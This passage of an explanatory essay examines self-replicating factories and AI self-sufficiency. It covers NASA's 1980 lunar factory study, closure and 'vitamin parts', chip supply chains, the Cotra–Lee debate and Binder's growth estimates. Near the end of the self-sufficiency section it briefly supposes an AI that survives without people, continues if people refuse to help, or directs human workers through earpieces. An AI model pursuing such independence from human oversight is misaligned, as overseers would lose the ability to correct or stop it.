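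Von Neumann's proof shows that a machine can copy itself in principle, but it leaves the engineering open because his machine floats in a sea of ready-made parts. Copying becomes trivial if those parts are complicated enough. Freitas and Gilbreath give the example of a robot that "reproduces" by putting a fuse into an otherwise finished robot. So we can't judge a claim about how small a self-copying machine could be without knowing what it gets from outside.

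### NASA's lunar factory

In 1980 a NASA-sponsored team studied whether a factory on the Moon could copy itself using only lunar soil and sunlight. The factory would start from a 100-tonne "seed" of robots and machinery. Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe how the robots would level the ground, melt soil into paving slabs with focused sunlight, and set up a round factory 120 metres across under a roof of solar cells. Mining robots would bring in soil, a chemical plant would extract the useful elements, and other machines would turn these into parts and assemble them. After a year of setup, the factory would make 100 tonnes of its own components every year, using about 1.7 megawatts of power.

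The seed is much larger than a roomful of equipment but tiny compared with a national industry. Freitas and Zachary assumed its mass instead of calculating the smallest mass that would work. They chose 100 tonnes partly because four Apollo missions could have landed about that much, and partly because earlier studies had suggested between 15 and 433 tonnes. A third reason was that some equipment could not be made much smaller. For example, the smallest practical acid plant for processing soil weighs about a tonne, and the design needed two slightly larger ones. The one-year copying time was also a trial value, and they called the whole design a proof of principle.

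Freitas and Zachary's growth forecast depends heavily on how the factories cooperate. If each factory makes one copy a year after the first year of setting up, total output reaches about 13 million tonnes a year after 18 years. They assumed that all the existing machines would work together on each copy, so that new machines could start work sooner. This increases growth from 2-fold to about 2.7-fold a year. They calculated that output could then reach about 4 billion tonnes a year over the same period, which was roughly the industrial output of the whole world and about 300 times the output without this cooperation.

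### What a missing 4 per cent does to growth

A set of machines has closure to the extent that it can make its own parts, measured by mass or by kind. A self-copying factory also has to supply its own energy and control its own work. *Are self replicating machines feasible* treats nearly complete closure of matter, energy and information as the most critical requirement, because the factory has to make every part of itself and every tool for making those parts.

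Earlier studies of manufacturing in space found that factories that did not copy themselves could reach 90 to 96 per cent closure. Engineers called the rest "vitamin parts" because a factory needs only small amounts of them but can't work without them. They included electronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

Suppose a 100-tonne factory can copy itself in a year with 96 per cent closure by mass, so each copy needs 4 tonnes of parts from outside. If outsiders supply only 4 tonnes a year, the factories can make only one copy a year between them, however many there are. Starting from one factory, there would be 11 after ten years, compared with 1,024 if parts were unlimited.

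Better closure delays this problem but doesn't remove it. The table assumes that the same 4 tonnes a year arrive from outside and that no factory wears out.

| Closure by mass | Outside parts per copy | Most copies possible in a year | Factories after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 per cent | 4 tonnes | 1 | 11 |
| 99 per cent | 1 tonne | 4 | 36 |
| 99.9 per cent | 100 kilograms | 40 | 224 |
| 99.99 per cent | 10 kilograms | 400 | 912 |
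| 100 per cent | None | Unlimited | 1,024 |

In every row but the last, the number of new factories built each year eventually becomes constant. If factories also wear out after 20 years, then at 96 per cent closure the total stops rising at 20, because every new factory then replaces an old one.

On Earth the outside supply would probably grow, because companies would make more of the parts if someone paid for them. But if those companies could expand by only 20 per cent a year, the factories would eventually grow at that rate too, even if they could otherwise double every year.

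The NASA team tried to avoid the problem completely. Its goal, according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), was 100 per cent closure for materials, parts and energy, though not necessarily for information, since people on Earth could direct the robots by remote control. To work towards this, the team designed machines that used few rare elements. A factory made from a typical American industrial mix of 84 elements would have to process about 3,000 kilograms of lunar soil for each kilogram of product, compared with 45 kilograms for a factory that used only 18 elements.

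A 100-tonne copy would therefore need about 4,500 tonnes of soil with the simpler design and 300,000 tonnes with the other. Yet both designs need at most 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product to reach 90 per cent closure. The last few per cent account for nearly all the extra digging, so Freitas and Gilbreath thought importing them might be cheaper.

These figures count chemical elements, not finished parts. The Moon has plenty of silicon, but someone still has to turn it into chips. Whenever designers add a machine to make a missing part, that machine may contain new kinds of parts of its own. Suppose the first design has 1,000 kinds of parts, and making each kind requires, on average, half a new kind. The total is

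1,000 + 500 + 250 + … = 2,000.

If each kind requires an average of 0.9 new kinds, the total is 10,000. If it requires one or more, the list never ends. The list can end, because the machines in the world economy, with people's help, already make all the machines in it. But Freitas and Gilbreath wrote that nobody knew the minimum size of a self-sufficient "machine economy".

### Why chips are the hardest part

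The lunar design included its own chip plant, which the team expected to weigh 7 tonnes. A leading microprocessor at the time had tens of thousands of transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing, while a leading AI chip now has more than 100 billion.

Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest patterns on these chips. One of these machines weighs well over 100 tonnes, more than NASA's seed, and has more than 100,000 parts. ASML buys from thousands of suppliers. Its machine performs only one kind of step in making a chip, so a chip factory also needs many other machines to add layers, etch them and look for faults, as well as extremely pure materials. Most of these machines contain chips too.

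How advanced the chips have to be depends on what they will run. Freitas and Zachary estimated that the lunar factory's computers would need about 2 gigabytes of data to operate it, and that a full description of the factory would take up 34 gigabytes. A modern phone can store that much, so fairly old chips might be enough to control such a factory. But an AI that has to build the hardware for more copies of itself needs chips that can run it, and today's best models run on the most advanced chips available. If someone found an algorithm as compact as the one Byrnes expects, a much simpler chip plant might be enough.

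The machines would also be of little use without the knowledge to run them. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, published in the magazine Asterisk, Ajeya Cotra of METR and Timothy B. Lee, who writes Understanding AI, debate how much of this knowledge AI could acquire. Lee imagines that everyone in the chip industry disappears, leaving only the machines and the textbooks. He thinks it could take the rest of humanity decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know things nobody has written down, such as which settings keep a particular machine from causing a fault.

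Cotra gives two reasons why AI might do better. Companies may train AI on this knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and a sufficiently intelligent AI could work out what was missing by reading, experimenting and learning from its mistakes. Lee is less sure about the profits because he expects that the routine work in chip factories is already automated and that people are there mainly to fix problems. Cotra points out that AI companies already want more chips than TSMC, the main manufacturer, can make, so anything that helps TSMC expand would be valuable.

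Lee's example is a strong argument against an AI suddenly managing without people. It is weaker against gradual automation, because AI could then learn from the experts while they were still working.

### When could AI do without people?

Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, calls an AI self-sufficient if it has enough physical infrastructure to maintain and expand itself without human labour. If a plague killed everyone, such an AI could keep its power stations running, repair its robots, and mine quartz to make new chips. Cotra proposed self-sufficiency as a clearer milestone than "artificial general intelligence" and thought it plausible within 5 to 10 years.

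In the debate, Cotra said self-sufficient AI was more likely than not within 10 years. Lee gave it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years, with a median estimate of 50 years and a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

Lee and Cotra disagree first about robots' bodies. Lee argues that the human hand has far more touch sensors and finer control than any robot hand. He says robots can dance fairly easily but struggle to pick something up without crushing it. Cotra thinks the main problem is more likely to be the robots' software, as she believes it was for self-driving cars. Companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, so if she is right, better software could quickly make many existing robots useful. Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most jobs, perhaps after people redesigned machines to have bigger knobs.

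Lee regards repair as an equally serious problem. With food and rest, a human body can work for decades, and a cut finger heals by itself. A robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week is not worth buying for most jobs. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to produce hundreds of millions of affordable robots, even after someone builds one with all the necessary abilities.

Lee's example is Starship, a company whose small delivery robots already worked well when he visited one of its sites six years earlier. The company has grown a lot, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee suspects that repairs, human help and low profits held it back. Starship's history is good evidence that robots don't spread automatically once they work. It is less relevant to a world where robots could build the factories for the AI industry, because the profits would be much larger.

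The last disagreement is about how many people the machines would still need. Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI. She suggests a future AI might manage with millions of robots and only a few thousand people, who could wear cameras and earpieces and follow its instructions. Lee expects this arrangement to become possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, but thinks it would take far more people, perhaps tens of millions, because jobs such as mining or repairing cables are spread across the world. If a robot can do only 99 per cent of the work at a mine in Chile, someone must be there to do the rest.

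A rough calculation supports Lee's number if the machines keep today's economy going. The world has more than 3 billion workers, and 1 per cent of their work would occupy over 30 million people. But many of them grow food, teach children, care for the sick or sell things to other people. An economy that existed only to make chips, power and robots could do without most of those jobs, so Cotra's smaller number isn't absurd. She would like someone to map every step in the production of AI and count the people it still needs.

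Cotra's forecast assumes that AI becomes much more intelligent. Her case is stronger if we are asking what happens after a takeoff in capability, because we can then take that assumption for granted. But better software would not by itself stop motors from wearing out or build millions of robots, so Lee's points about repair and production still apply.

A fast takeoff doesn't require self-sufficiency, because people could keep doing the jobs that robots can't. Self-sufficiency matters if people refuse to help, or if the AI would have to survive without them.

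### How fast could an automated economy grow?

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Forethought expected physical growth to speed up in three stages. AI would first direct human workers, then robots would replace those workers, and finally nanotechnology would replace ordinary factories. It estimated that robot factories using existing technology could copy themselves about once a year.

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, reached a similar figure from economic data. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), he argues that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year without any new technology. He started from official tables of what each American industry buys from every other. Steelmakers, for example, buy machinery and power, and machinery makers buy steel. From these tables he calculated how fast all the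 industries could expand together if robots and computers replaced the workers and all output went into further expansion.

In a separate calculation in *The AI industrial explosion part 4*, Binder also assumed that factories ran at the rates they might reach in an emergency, and removed equipment that only serves human workers. The economy could then double every seven months, or about every 17 months if it ran entirely on electricity from present-day solar panels.

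These figures are upper limits because today's economy mostly makes consumer goods rather than machines that make other machines, so it would first have to build up the industries that growth requires. The figures also assume that robots can take over every job. Denain and Rivière point out in *How fast could robot production scale up* that software can spread almost instantly, but someone has to build each robot from physical parts.

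Binder expects robots to be cheap. His article in AI Frontiers gives the example of a $30,000 robot that does the work of someone paid $30 an hour. Working day and night, it earns back its price in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. If it spent two thirds of its time charging or under repair, earning back its price would take about four months. That would still be a good investment, so Lee's worry about repair is decisive only if robots break down very often or cost a lot to fix.

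The tables also suggest that the hardest part of the economy to copy need not be the slowest to grow. Binder calculated each industry's payback time, which is how long its equipment takes to produce enough of its own product to replace itself, including what its suppliers use. This was about ten days for computing and more than a year and a half for solar electricity. However, the calculation assumes that someone knows how to build another working chip factory.

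Binder then designed a solar power system meant to copy itself as fast as possible. Its panels are plastic films weighing about 100 grams per square metre, and robots would roll them out and staple them to the ground. The films would last one year instead of 25. Batteries made mostly of iron would store power for the night, and power lines would carry it 1,000 kilometres.

Such a system would take about 10.4 days to produce the energy needed to make another one. Building the factories takes energy too, and the faster the economy grows, the less time each factory has had to earn that energy back. If g is the growth rate per day, Binder's figures give

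g × (10.4 + 154g) = 1.

The calculated growth rate is about 5.4 per cent a day, so the system doubles in 13 days. Including the time needed to process materials and build the factories raises the doubling time to 16 days. Binder's other designs double in between about ten days and a month, even with long transport delays.

The weakest parts of the design are those that nobody has used on a large scale. The battery's catalyst must last a year, but researchers have tested it for only hundreds of hours. The panels contain iodine and caesium, and known reserves of both would run out at about 100 terawatts, compared with 18 terawatts today. A system that started at today's level and doubled every 16 days would reach that limit in about 40 days. Builders could get iodine from seawater and might find a panel design without caesium, but each change would take time. Binder also used an AI model to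 estimate how light the factories could be, and he warns against taking his precise energy figures too seriously.

He argues only that energy would not prevent such fast growth. He thinks robots and chips could be a tighter limit, because they need longer supply chains and more advanced factories. His estimates are also little help in finding the smallest possible system. A power network with lines 1,000 kilometres long is far larger than a minimal system, and we can't work out from tables for a whole national economy which industries the machines could do without.

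Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) calls for more studies like Binder's work on energy, the only public example Epoch AI could think of. In these studies, researchers would choose a specific technology, state their assumptions about AI, and estimate how long the AI would take to develop it. Epoch AI cites past successes, such as Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's calculation in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach space, 41 years before one did. But it admits that it picked these examples to support its case, and that the failures might look much worse.

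A study of this kind can show that something is physically possible without showing that anyone will do it. Someone who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, objected that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little evidence of how likely it is.

### Molecular manufacturing as a shortcut

If Drexler's molecular machines worked as he proposed, a self-sustaining system could be much smaller. The same equipment could make almost every part from a few common elements, so the list of parts would be short. The 2001 plan to order proteins by mail was one suggestion for how an AI could build the first of these machines.

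Living cells prove that something microscopic can copy itself. The fastest single-celled algae double every couple of hours, and they need little more than light, air, water and some minerals. But *The AI industrial explosion part 4* notes that they can't generate electricity, form large solid structures or send energy over long distances. Binder estimates that nanotechnology that had to store power overnight and send it across a country would still take weeks to double. If it did everything locally, he can't rule out a doubling time of several days for energy production.

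The best-known objection came from Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist. In a public argument with Drexler between 2001 and 2003, he said that a machine could not pick up single atoms and place them in chosen positions, because its fingers would also be made of atoms and would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to let go. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and pointed to enzymes and ribosomes, the parts of cells that hold molecules in position while they react. Smalley answered that these work in water, where they can't make materials such as steel or silicon crystals.

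Drexler was right that holding molecules in place can control chemical reactions, because every cell does it. But cells don't show that machines could do the same with the hard, dry materials his factories would need. Since 1989 researchers have been able to move single atoms with the tip of a microscope, and they later folded DNA into small shapes, including simple moving arms. Nobody has used either method to build a machine that can copy itself.

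In a passage that Epoch AI quotes, Cotra expects a large population of superhuman AIs to invent this kind of technology within a year or two. Lee thinks it may need a different approach that takes decades to develop. How long it takes depends partly on how many experiments have to happen one after another, since running more experiments in parallel would not shorten that sequence. A thousand experiments in sequence would take nearly three years at one a day, but about six weeks at one an hour.
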